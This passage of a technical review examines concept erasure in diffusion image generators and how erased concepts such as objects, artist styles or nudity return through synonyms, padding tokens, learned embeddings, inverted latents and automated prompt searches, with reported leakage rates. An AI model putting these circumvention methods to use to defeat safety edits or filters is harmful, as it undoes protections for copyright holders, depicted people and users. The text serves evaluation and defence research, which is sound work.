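# How forgotten concepts return in unlearned image and multimodal models: leftover text conditioning, safety filters and other input channels

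## What does it mean for a model to forget a concept, and where can the concept survive?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces something its developers want removed, without retraining it from scratch. In image generators the target is usually a concept, such as a painter's style, a person's face, or a class of object like a church or a fish. Many papers call this concept erasure. Demand comes from copyright claims, privacy requests and safety rules, which often reach developers after training. Retraining is expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model with public weights, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues noted in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023).

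Their alternative needed only the concept's name and brief fine-tuning. Later tests did not support their claim that nobody could circumvent it, even with access to the model's weights. The reasons lie in how an image generator divides work among its parts.

### One prompt, part by part

When a user types "a church at dusk" into Stable Diffusion, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The rest of the model receives only the vectors.

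The program also generates a block of random Gaussian noise. The block is much smaller than the finished picture because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the image, called the latent. A second network, the denoiser, estimates which part of the noisy latent is noise. The program removes some of the estimated noise and repeats the process, often for 50 steps. Starting from different noise produces a different picture of a church.

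The denoiser acquires this skill by a simple exercise. Training takes a captioned picture, compresses it, adds a known amount of noise and makes the network guess the noise. The loss is the average squared error of the guess:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption, $\epsilon$ is the noise that was added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of that noise by a network with weights $\theta$. Nothing in this loss assigns churches to a particular place in the network. The denoiser's information about churches is spread over whichever weights help it separate noise from the image of a church.

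The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, as *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert each token vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query. The layer compares the query with the keys and mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. A patch where a tower is forming would draw mainly on the value for "church", and the sky behind it on the value for "dusk".

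An object's appearance also depends on layers outside cross-attention. In the earlier paper, Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car from different prompts and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. Self-attention, which passes information between regions of the image, contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt included the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on that word.

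Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the pull of the prompt. At each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt, which gives a guess $\hat\epsilon_c$, and once without, which gives $\hat\epsilon_\varnothing$. It then extrapolates from the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha\,(\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The bracket is the change that the prompt makes to the guess, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies that change. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for unlearned image models, sets $\alpha$ to 7.5. Guidance works only if the denoiser was trained both with and without captions, so the denoiser also learns to generate images without a caption.

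After the last step, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels. A deployed system may also filter prompts or finished images. Stable Diffusion's image checker returns a black picture when it detects unsafe content.

### What each kind of unlearning changes

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of the first 2023 paper, turns the guidance formula around. It keeps a frozen copy of the original weights, $\theta^*$, and fine-tunes new weights $\theta$ towards this target:

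$$\hat\epsilon_c^{\,\mathrm{new}}\leftarrow\hat\epsilon_\varnothing^{\,\mathrm{old}}-\eta\,(\hat\epsilon_c^{\,\mathrm{old}}-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing^{\,\mathrm{old}})$$

The guesses marked "old" come from the frozen copy, $c$ is now the concept's name, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. This is classifier-free guidance with $\alpha$ replaced by $-\eta$. When the prompt is "church", the new model should predict what the old one predicted with no prompt, pushed away from churches. The derivation starts by making an image $x$ less likely the more readily the original model would label it $c$, so that $P_\theta(x)\propto P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$. Training runs for 1,000 updates and needs no photographs, since the model being edited generates its own half-denoised examples and the frozen copy supplies the targets.

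The choice of layers matters as much as the target. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and erasing Van Gogh's style this way hardly changed other painters' styles. ESD-u tunes the denoiser's remaining layers and acts more globally, so Gandikota and colleagues recommended it for content that can appear without being named. (*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) instead describes ESD-u as fine-tuning all parameters.) Results varied widely between objects. After ESD-u, a classifier recognised a tench, a freshwater fish, in 9.6% of images generated from its name, down from 78.4%. For churches the figure fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edited model tended to remove the crosses but keep the building.

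Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. It calculates new versions of $W_k$ and $W_v$ from a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve:

$$\min_W\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

To erase a painter, the editor sets $v_i^*=W^{\mathrm{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the vector for a neutral word such as "art". The painter's name then produces the keys and values that "art" used to produce, while the vectors in $P$ produce what they always did. Because the objective is quadratic, its minimum has an exact solution. Let the columns of a matrix $C_E$ be the vectors to erase, those of $V$ their targets in the same order, and those of $C_P$ the vectors to preserve. Then

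$$W=\big(VC_E^\top+W^{\mathrm{old}}C_PC_P^\top\big)\big(C_EC_E^\top+C_PC_P^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute. When a name has several tokens, the edit works on the last one. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists with little loss of image quality on ordinary captions, but found severe damage at 500. The equation constrains only the vectors on the two lists, so its effect on any other vector is a by-product. The method also carries over to newer generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. The same paper describes MACE, which trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons in a closed-form step.

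Adversarially trained methods search for inputs that bring the concept back and train against them as part of unlearning. Receler starts from ESD and adds learned adversarial prompts and a regularisation term meant to confine the change to the concept. STEREO first searches for such prompts, then runs a round of fine-tuning. RECE uses only closed-form edits, repeatedly removing vectors from which the concept could be regenerated.

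AdvUnlearn, also built on ESD, edits the text encoder instead. In tests on several layers of both the encoder and the denoiser, editing the encoder made the model more robust to adversarial prompts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that earlier tracing experiments located visual attributes mainly in the first self-attention block of CLIP's text encoder, which may explain why so small an edit could be enough. The paper's method, HiRM, updates only that block, and the edited encoder can also be used with Flux, a different image generator. The edit leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw whatever it could before.

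Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the guidance at each step to steer the image away from listed concepts. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a guidance-based unlearning method. Under a stricter definition, which requires a change to the model, SLD is a safety component. *Obliviate* (2026) makes the same distinction and holds that weight edits are much harder to circumvent than this kind of steering.

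| Method | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Text encoder, the denoiser's other layers, image decoder |
| ESD-u | The denoiser's other layers | Text encoder, cross-attention, image decoder |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Text encoder, the rest of the denoiser, image decoder |
| Receler | Denoiser, through a small number of trained parameters | Text encoder, image decoder |
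| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Denoiser, image decoder |
| SLD | The guidance calculation | All weights |

No method can edit the starting noise, because it is an input and has no weights. This list of methods is far from complete. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) adds methods that prune the neurons responding to a concept, and others that decide from context whether to suppress it. Nearly all of this work concerns diffusion models. Researchers have studied erasure far less in autoregressive generators, which produce an image token by token, much as a language model writes text.

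### Suppression, removal and the model that never learned

The usual standard for complete forgetting is a model that never saw the data. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey, state it formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the part to forget. The reference model is $A(D\setminus D_f)$. For any set $R$ of possible outcomes, let $p(R)$ be the probability that retraining ends in $R$, and $q(R)$ the probability that unlearning the original model does. The unlearning procedure meets the standard if, for every $R$,

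$$p(R)\le e^{\varepsilon}q(R)+\delta$$

and the same holds with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one by any test.

This reference is hard to build for a concept because someone must first identify which data to leave out. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues noted that earlier unlearning research assumed the relevant training items could be identified, whereas a model learns a visual concept from a large and unknown share of its data. A holiday photograph captioned "Tuscany" may teach it something about churches. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of leaving the data out, and it only partly succeeded. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found nudity in 417 of its images, against 796 for version 1.4. Researchers therefore tend to compare an unlearned model with the unedited original.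 That comparison measures how much of the concept was removed, but it doesn't show how much of it a model trained without the data could still produce.

Most of the methods above were not designed to meet the retrained standard. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of the outputs. It argues that treating the two as interchangeable leads lawmakers and developers to expect more of unlearning than it can deliver. Under this distinction, ESD and UCE are suppression methods even though they alter weights, because both define success by how the model responds to the concept's name.

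In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between two ways an edit can work inside the model. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the prompt and leaves the knowledge in place, while destruction-based removal makes the concept's images unlikely under any guidance. They point out that the usual check, prompting the model with the concept's name and looking at the picture, cannot distinguish the two. A diffusion model gives a coherent picture even for a random string of letters, so an edited model that responds to "dog" with a picture of something else may still have its knowledge of dogs.

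To separate the two mechanisms, Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each edit and watched what the model drew in place of the concept, 25 images at a time. Two of the methods they tested were gradient ascent, which trains directly against the concept, and the task-vector method, which fine-tunes towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. Under both, images moved steadily away from the original and often settled on a single replacement. ESD gave more varied replacements, and these changed less and less as the edits got stronger. That fits the theory, although they concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) sets a stricter criterion, that no likely starting noise should lead an erased model to a good image of the concept.

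How much the distinction matters depends on who holds the model. A company that offers the public only a prompt box may find suppression sufficient. Once it releases the weights, users can supply other inputs and run the model's parts separately.

### Three ways back

Reported cases of forgotten concepts returning can be sorted by these parts. Sarwar and colleagues name three kinds in one sentence, writing that attacks on unlearned models "exploit residual conditioning, safety, or cross-modal pathways", but they do not define the three or sort the evidence among them. The experiments come from separate papers on different questions.

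Residual text conditioning runs from the text encoder into cross-attention. ESD and UCE don't change the encoder, so "a church at dusk" produces the same vectors before and after the edit. The edit changes only how the denoiser responds to vectors, and it was fitted to the concept's name. Vectors from other words may still produce an image of a church.

A safety component works alongside the generator and can be a filter on prompts or images, a guidance term like SLD's, or a detachable module. The denoiser keeps its full ability to draw the concept, so the concept returns when the component fails to suppress it or when someone removes the component.

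A forgotten concept may also be reachable through inputs other than the text prompt. Image-editing software can run generation backwards from a photograph to find a starting noise that reproduces it, which is called latent inversion, and many systems accept a picture alongside the text. An unlearning edit trained only on the word "church" had no examples of either input. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, raise a similar problem. A fact that such a model no longer gives in reply to a written question might still appear when the question comes with a photograph.

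The groups overlap in some cases. A learned embedding, for example, is an artificial word vector fitted to reference images. It enters through cross-attention, as a word would, but its content comes from the images. Weng and colleagues treat it as a separate input type, alongside text prompts and inverted latents.

### Reading a leakage rate

Two measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output a classifier recognises as the forgotten concept. The concept reproduction rate, which Weng and colleagues introduced, is the share of generated images in which GroundingDINO, an object detector, finds the concept. One attempt can produce several images. In one of their tests, Lu and colleagues ran each attempt several times and kept the image closest to the concept, which gives the concept more chances to appear than a count over all images would.

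The tester's access to the model also matters. In a white-box test, the tester has the unlearned model's weights and can use them to optimize an input. Liu and colleagues assume this access on the grounds that many applications are built on openly available versions of Stable Diffusion. In a black-box test, the tester doesn't have the weights, but the term covers at least two situations. Sarwar and colleagues describe attacks that can only query the model, and only a limited number of times. Weng and colleagues prepare the input on a standard model with the same architecture and then transfer it to the unlearned one, so their tester still needs a model closely related to the target.

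Even for plain prompts that name the object, reported figures for the same method vary widely. For ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original paper reported that ESD-u left the erased object recognisable in 12.6% of images, averaged over ten classes. Lu and colleagues measured 1.0% for ESD-u and 3.6% for ESD-x, while Weng and colleagues found 26.5% for ESD. The ranking of methods also changes. UCE's rate was 4.4% in the tests by Lu and colleagues, higher than either version of ESD, but 18.5% in the tests by Weng and colleagues, lower than ESD.

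Part of the gap comes from how the two papers measured whether the object was present. The original ESD paper counted an object only if it was an ImageNet classifier's top label for the whole image, whereas a detector only has to find it somewhere in the image. The baselines also differ, since on unedited Stable Diffusion the classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of images (only 15.6% for cassette players) and the detector found it in 96.1%. Dividing by these baselines still leaves a gap, with ESD retaining about 16% of the original rate in one paper and 28% in the other.

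The averages also depend on which objects are tested. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, which used 150 plain prompts per class, UCE left birds in 3.3% of images and automobiles in 44.0%. A list with more vehicles would have made UCE's average considerably worse.

Some papers report CLIP similarity, which measures how closely an image matches the concept's name and can conflict with the classifier's result. Among the seven methods Lu and colleagues tested with plain prompts, gradient ascent had one of the lowest recognition rates, 0.6%, but the highest CLIP similarity. Changing the base model also complicates comparisons, because newer generators predict a velocity where Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD with the loss rewritten for such models and an extra penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. Although this version and the 2023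 method are both called ESD, their leakage rates measure the results of different edits.

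## How can ordinary wording still carry a concept whose name has been erased?

The text encoder mixes the meanings of a prompt's words before passing them to the denoiser, so the denoiser never receives a concept's name on its own. After an edit to erase "church", information about churches can still arrive in the vector for another word in the prompt, such as "dusk", or through a prompt that uses "chapel" instead. Both are residual text conditioning, and neither depends on the automated prompt searches that other experiments use.

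### How a word's meaning spreads through a prompt

Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder always outputs 77 vectors, one for each token position. "A church at dusk" fills six positions with a start token, four words and an end token. Version 1.4 fills the other 71 with more copies of the end token. The 77 tokens then pass through self-attention blocks, where each position adds in a weighted mix of what other positions contain. *TEA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for text encoders, explains that the output at each position therefore depends on the whole prompt, not only on the token there.

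CLIP's attention is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In "a church at dusk", the vectors for "at", "dusk" and every end token can therefore contain information about churches, while the vector for "a" cannot. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes that in "An image of Church", the vector for "Church" also picks up weak information from the words before it. Editing that vector slightly disturbs those words too, which the paper gives as one reason its method did not preserve other concepts perfectly.

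Such traces can be enough to produce a picture. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a prompt containing "puppy" and replaced that word's vector with the vector of the final end token, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. The paper shows sample images but does not report how often this happened.

*Padding Tone* (2025) measured how much of a prompt's meaning the end token holds. It kept the end token's vector and replaced all the others with vectors from a padding-only prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2, the resulting images matched the original prompt with an average CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for images from the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. The end token holds this much meaning because CLIP's training compares its vector alone with the picture, so that vector has to summarise the whole caption.

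In the same two models, the padding after the end token contributed almost nothing. *TRCE* (2025), which examined prompts that implied nudity, found that the last positions had a larger effect. It switched off cross-attention to the end tokens a few at a time. With all of them off, the model drew the person in the prompt clothed, but the nudity returned if even one or two were left on. The two findings are compatible if the padding consists of copies of the end token, as it does in version 1.4, which *Padding Tone* did not test.

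Training also affects what padding carries. *Padding Tone* tested LLaMA-UNet, a generator whose developers had trained its text encoder for image generation. Images made from its padding alone were closer to the model's normal output than images made from the prompt's words alone were (a distance of 0.48 versus 7.37 on a standard measure). An edit to the word vectors alone would miss much of the signal in such a model. However, the experiments used only intact models, so they show where the information is but not whether it survives a particular unlearning method.

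UCE fitted its edit to a name's last token, not to these other positions. *ACE* (2025) considers an even simpler edit that blocks the concept's token in cross-attention. This stops the token from passing information directly to the image, but fails if other words invoke the concept.

The MACE method first deals with the words that appear alongside the name. It solves an equation like UCE's, but targets the vectors of these words, so that each produces the keys and values it would have if, say, "sky" replaced "airplane" in the prompt. This step excludes the name's own keys. The small add-ons described earlier then reduce the attention that the name receives.

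In a trial with 100 celebrities, a face classifier recognised the targets in 96.5% of the original model's images. Treating only the neighbouring words lowered this to 67.8%, and the complete method lowered it to 4.3%. Lu, Wang and colleagues did not test treating the name alone, so the trial cannot show how much would have leaked through the neighbouring words after such an edit.

*TEA* comes closer to that comparison. It trains the encoder so that its output for a prompt containing the concept resembles its output for a neutral prompt at every position. When the training covered only the concept's own tokens, erasure was less effective against adversarial prompts prepared without access to the model. This is the expected result under the paper's account, because the unchanged denoiser can still pick up the concept from any position left out of training.

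### Why erasing one vector leaves part of another

A prompt that omits the name altogether raises a different problem, which an invented example in two dimensions can illustrate. (Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses text vectors with 768 dimensions.) Suppose that a model's tendency to draw a church depends on the text vector $x=(x_1,x_2)$ as follows:

$$r(x)=x_1+0.5\,x_2$$

Let the name "church" have the vector $(1,0)$ and a paraphrase, such as "a parish's place of worship", the vector $(0.6,0.8)$. Both produce a response of 1. Now an edit removes the first axis, so that $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(0,x_2)$:

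$$r(\text{name}):\;1\to 0\qquad r(\text{paraphrase}):\;0.6+0.5\times0.8=1.0\;\to\;0.5\times0.8=0.4$$

A test with the name alone would report complete erasure, although the paraphrase keeps 40% of its response.

The editor cannot always avoid this. Suppose "stone" has the vector $(0,1)$ and should keep its meaning. If UCE's equation starts from an identity matrix, maps "church" to zero and preserves "stone", its solution is

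$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This edit removes the first axis. A linear map of the plane is determined by its values on two independent vectors, so the editor can't also adjust it for the paraphrase. To suppress the concept under every wording, the editor would have to remove the direction $(1,0.5)$, on which the response depends. But that would move "stone" from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.4,0.8)$ and change its meaning.

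A real denoiser is nonlinear and has many more dimensions, so a response of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of images would show a church. But the conflict between catching other wordings and sparing other concepts also appears in real models.

### Synonyms, subclasses and added adjectives

Lu, Wang and colleagues erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of object images, from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 200 images from the class name and 200 from each of three synonyms, then used CLIP to classify them. After erasure with UCE, CLIP recognised the object in 13.5% of images for the names and 23.2% for the synonyms. The rates in the original model were 98.6% and 83.6%, so recognition fell to about 14% of its original rate for names and 28% for synonyms. The gap was much wider for automobiles, at 4.7% for the name and 37.3% for synonyms.

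ESD-u showed almost no such gap, with 18.3% for the names and 16.3% for the synonyms. That fits with its edit having a more global effect. The edit also did more damage to the nine classes that should have been kept, which CLIP recognised in 86.8% of ESD-u's images, compared with 98.5% of UCE's.

Synonym tests need a baseline from the original model for every word. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested candidate synonyms by classifying the original model's images with an ImageNet classifier. "Church" was the top label for 84.4% of images generated from "church", 87.5% from "minster" and 80.0% from "chapel", but only 50.0% from "cathedral" and 32.5% from "basilica". An auditor who tested an unlearned model with "basilica" and got 30% might conclude that erasure had worked when hardly anything had changed. The paper found no good synonyms for some objects,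 such as golf balls, which limits this kind of test.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a larger test called SEE. Each prompt names one of 79 everyday objects, with up to three adjectives for size, colour and material. Each type of adjective has three values or is left out, which gives $4^3=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The objects belong to eleven broader classes, such as vehicles and kitchen items. Saha and colleagues generated four images per prompt with each model and checked them for the object using CLIP and three vision-language models.

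They used these prompts in two tests. In one, they erased a target such as "car" and looked for it in images generated from prompts with and without adjectives. In the other, they erased the name of a broader class, such as "vehicle", and prompted for its members. The table gives the CLIP results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent. The SPM method attaches a small adapter to the model.

| Model | Erased target, with and without adjectives | Members of the erased class "vehicle" | Members of the erased class "kitchen" | Concepts that should have stayed |
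|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 95.7 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 94.2 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 91.6 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 94.8 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 93.2 | 64.9 | 54.9 |

Even the best method left the target in almost a quarter of the images. Saha and colleagues found that leakage increased as the prompt moved away from the erased wording, whether they measured distance by the number of changed adjectives or by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors. In one of their illustrations, a model no longer drew a bird when asked for "a bird" but still drew one when asked for "a red bird".

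Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars, buses and bicycles. In seven of the eleven classes, all six methods left a rate above 80%. (The count in the paper's text is eight, but its figures for electronics go as low as 78.6%.) AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder but did no better than the other methods on vehicles, because changing the encoder offers little protection if the edit covers only the general term.

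Whether this counts as a failure to forget depends on the instruction. SEE defines a concept as including all its subclasses, as most people would if they asked a developer to remove vehicles. But the methods were given only the word, and they did largely suppress pictures for it. The classification test may also overstate what remains, because CLIP must assign every image to one of the eleven classes, even if the image only faintly resembles any of them. Still, the rate barely differs from the unedited model's, so the vehicles were almost certainly recognisable.

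After a model unlearns an object, an adjective that described it in the prompt can still affect the rest of the image. Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave the erased object an attribute and added a second object, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". In the unedited model, the second object took on the attribute in 35.0% of images. After unlearning, the figure rose to between 52.1% with UCE and 61.1% with SPM. In one example, the wooden bench disappeared but the bird beside it became wooden.

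A concept can survive even when every listed variant of its name is erased. When Saha and colleagues erased all the adjective variants of "couch" at once, the models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, but two of the four methods in their illustration still produced something like a couch.

### Training on many prompts instead of one word

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single keyword specifies a concept both too narrowly and too broadly. It is too narrow because people can describe the same thing in many ways; a banana is also "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". They also found that a model usually still drew the concept after they added noise to the keyword's text vector, so the concept occupies a region around that vector rather than a single point. The keyword is too broad because its vector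 shares features with neighbouring concepts, so erasing "man", for example, also harms "woman".

Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, puts the name into varied contexts. For methods like ESD that train on the denoiser's output, it minimises

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c+c_a)\rVert_2^2$$

averaged over contexts $c$. The edited network is $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ and the original $\epsilon_\theta$, while $c_e$ is the name to erase and $c_a$ a neutral replacement. For a church, the training might pair "a church in the snow" with "a building in the snow". A language model writes the prompts, and the procedure keeps only those from which the original model reliably draws the concept.

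Using whole prompts this way in UCE would also erase the context, including snow. Pham and colleagues instead give the name's vector a weight of 0.999 and blend in a small amount of other concepts. Increasing the share of other concepts barely improved erasure and badly damaged the concepts that the model should have kept.

They erased ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate how closely 2,000 images resembled them, on a scale converted to 0–100. Diversified training cut ESD's score from 11.8 to 5.5 and UCE's from 4.5 to 2.8. ESD's preservation score for other celebrities rose from 31.7 to 46.2, but UCE's fell from 31.4 to 24.4. The gains were less consistent for Mario, the video game character. ESD's score fell from 16.3 to 13.5, but UCE's rose from 21.8 to 26.6, so the diversified version of UCE erased him less well.

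Pham and colleagues also tried prompts that evoked Mario without naming him, using AP, a fine-tuning method designed to protect other concepts. The resemblance score was 38.1 after ordinary AP and 33.8 after the diversified version. On the full set of Mario prompts, the same models scored 12.7 and 8.6, so indirect descriptions were still much more effective at bringing Mario back. This is understandable, because every training context includes the name. Varying the words around it helps with leakage through neighbouring positions, but does not teach the model to reject a description that omits the name. Training on the most complex prompts made ESD's erasure worse, apparently because the added scenery weakened the signal of the person to forget.

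### Why telling the model to leave something out fails

A user might hope to get the same effect without editing the model, by telling it in the prompt to forget the concept. Some language models can follow such instructions. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators with ten concepts. In each prompt, they asked the model to forget a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then asked for a picture of it.

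They began with the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each prompt's vector with the vector for a plain mention of the concept. Adding an instruction to forget the concept lowered the cosine similarity by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that repeated the concept without the instruction had a comparable similarity, which suggests that the rewording caused the small drop. Deleting the concept's name from the prompt lowered the similarity by 0.241, whereas deleting words such as "forget" made almost no difference. The prompt's vector therefore depended strongly on the name and very little on the instruction to forget it.

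The images showed even less effect, with average similarity to the concept changing by 0.0006 across eight images per concept and type of prompt. Zhang and colleagues also added up the cross-attention that each group of words received over the denoising steps. The instruction words received a noticeable share, but the concept's share fell by only about 0.004. Attention to "forget" adds another input to the picture without cancelling the value that the name supplies. A plausible reason is that CLIP was trained on captions, which rarely mention what a picture lacks.

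The main test uses a prompt that contradicts itself by asking a model to forget Van Gogh and then to draw him, so even a system that understood both sentences might reasonably draw him. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that only asked for an image without any of Van Gogh's characteristics, and Stable Diffusion XL still produced images in his style. They reported these as examples, without rates, and the study covers only generators with CLIP-style encoders. In those models, naming a concept to exclude it puts the concept into the conditioning.

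### Two text paths in Flux

Flux encodes each prompt twice, once with CLIP and once with T5, a language model trained only on text. According to the supplement to *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2026), CLIP supplies one coarse vector for the whole prompt. Flux combines this vector with the current noise level and uses the result to adjust the network's layers. T5 supplies a detailed vector for each token, and Flux joins these with the image's vectors in one sequence.

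Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image positions all take part in a single attention calculation:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\mathrm{txt}},Q_{\mathrm{img}}]\,[K_{\mathrm{txt}},K_{\mathrm{img}}]^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The subscripts mark text and image positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. In Stable Diffusion, image positions attend to text vectors that stay the same throughout generation. In Flux, text positions also have queries, so they take in information from one another and from the image, and their vectors change from block to block.

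Information about a concept can spread to other tokens in the prompt. T5's attention runs in both directions, as *TEA* notes, so even the "a" before "church" can carry information about churches. Padding tokens can also pick up information during generation. *Padding Tone* found little of the prompt in Flux's padding when it left the text encoder. But when the image could take information only from the padding during denoising, the results had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to images from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 for a control with empty padding. Most of the specific content stayed in the word tokens. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, the padding alone produced the cozy look but did not match the rest of the prompt well.

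T5 also makes it harder to guess which wordings lie near an erased name. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between prompts with and without nudity across 50 pairs, then looked for the individual words closest to that direction. In CLIP's vocabulary the closest words were near-synonyms, but in T5's they were unrelated words such as "matter" and "leader". They conclude that T5 represents meaning at the sentence level. In the supplement, Flux still drew a red car on a mountain highway after they shuffled the words of the prompt, although this was a single example. A short list of synonyms would be a weak basis for editing or auditing a model that uses T5.

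It is unclear how much the CLIP path contributes. According to the supplement, optimizing CLIP's vectors in Flux had a negligible effect on the image. That is hard to reconcile with HiRM, whose edited CLIP encoder also works with Flux. If T5 supplies most of a concept's detail, an edit to CLIP should leave much of that detail in place.

Methods built for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion do not transfer easily to Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux. *GEM* (2026) could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 because that model combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before the projection that UCE would edit. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes the partial removal of concepts in Flux, which it calls "concept residue", to the model's lack of cross-attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found that existing methods for Flux all essentially suppressed attention at the positions of the concept's own tokens. *EraseAnything++*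 warns that such targeting fails when the token mapping shifts, so the model still draws the concept.

Some of these edits failed even when the prompt used the erased name. Jiang and colleagues tested ten kinds of object, including cars, towers and cats, with simple prompts such as "a photo of" each one. CLIP recognised the object in 49.3% of images after concept ablation, a 2023 method that trains the model to treat a name as a more general term, and in 25.4% after EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux. There is no object rate for unedited Flux, so these figures don't show how much each edit achieved. Van Gogh's style was much easier to suppress, with a style classifier ranking it first in 2% of images after concept ablation and in none after ESD or EraseAnything. Because the prompts named the objects, the object rates measure how well each edit worked on its own target, before any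 change of wording.

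## How much returns when prompts or word vectors are searched for?

Hand-written synonyms cover a few dozen wordings at most. An automated search can try thousands, including strings that nobody would think of typing, so it can more broadly test whether any text input still elicits the concept from the unlearned model. One working input is enough to show that the concept can return, but a search that finds none is inconclusive because it may have missed an input that works.

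### Words, word vectors and prompt vectors

Testers search among three kinds of input. A discrete prompt consists of tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary, so anyone could type it. A learned embedding is an artificial word vector fed into the encoder with the rest of the sentence. Continuous prompt vectors replace the encoder's output, so all 77 vectors passed to cross-attention can take any value.

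Let $c(y)$ be the encoder's output for a string of words $y$, and $c(v)$ its output for any sequence of word vectors $v$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4,

$$\{c(y)\}\subset\{c(v)\}\subset\mathbb{R}^{77\times 768}$$

The largest set contains a vector for every typed prompt, but most of its vectors match no prompt. An edit could therefore block every possible prompt and still leave vectors that produce an image of a church, and anyone with the weights could supply those vectors.

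Finding an input and using it require different kinds of access. Anyone with a prompt box can use a discrete prompt, but finding it may have required the unlearned model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes attacks that work with the image model's internal representations from attacks that need only CLIP.

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this access matters by testing three searches on the same unlearned model, ESD. The test prompts produced nudity in the original model but not in ESD. A search that used only CLIP and an example image found a prompt that brought the nudity back in 12.5% of cases. A search that used the unlearned model succeeded in 26.6%, and the paper's own method, P4D, which compares the unlearned model with the original, succeeded in 50.7%.

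### The first searches, in 2023

ESD appeared in March 2023. Between August and October of that year, researchers published four search methods that brought concepts back from ESD and similar models.

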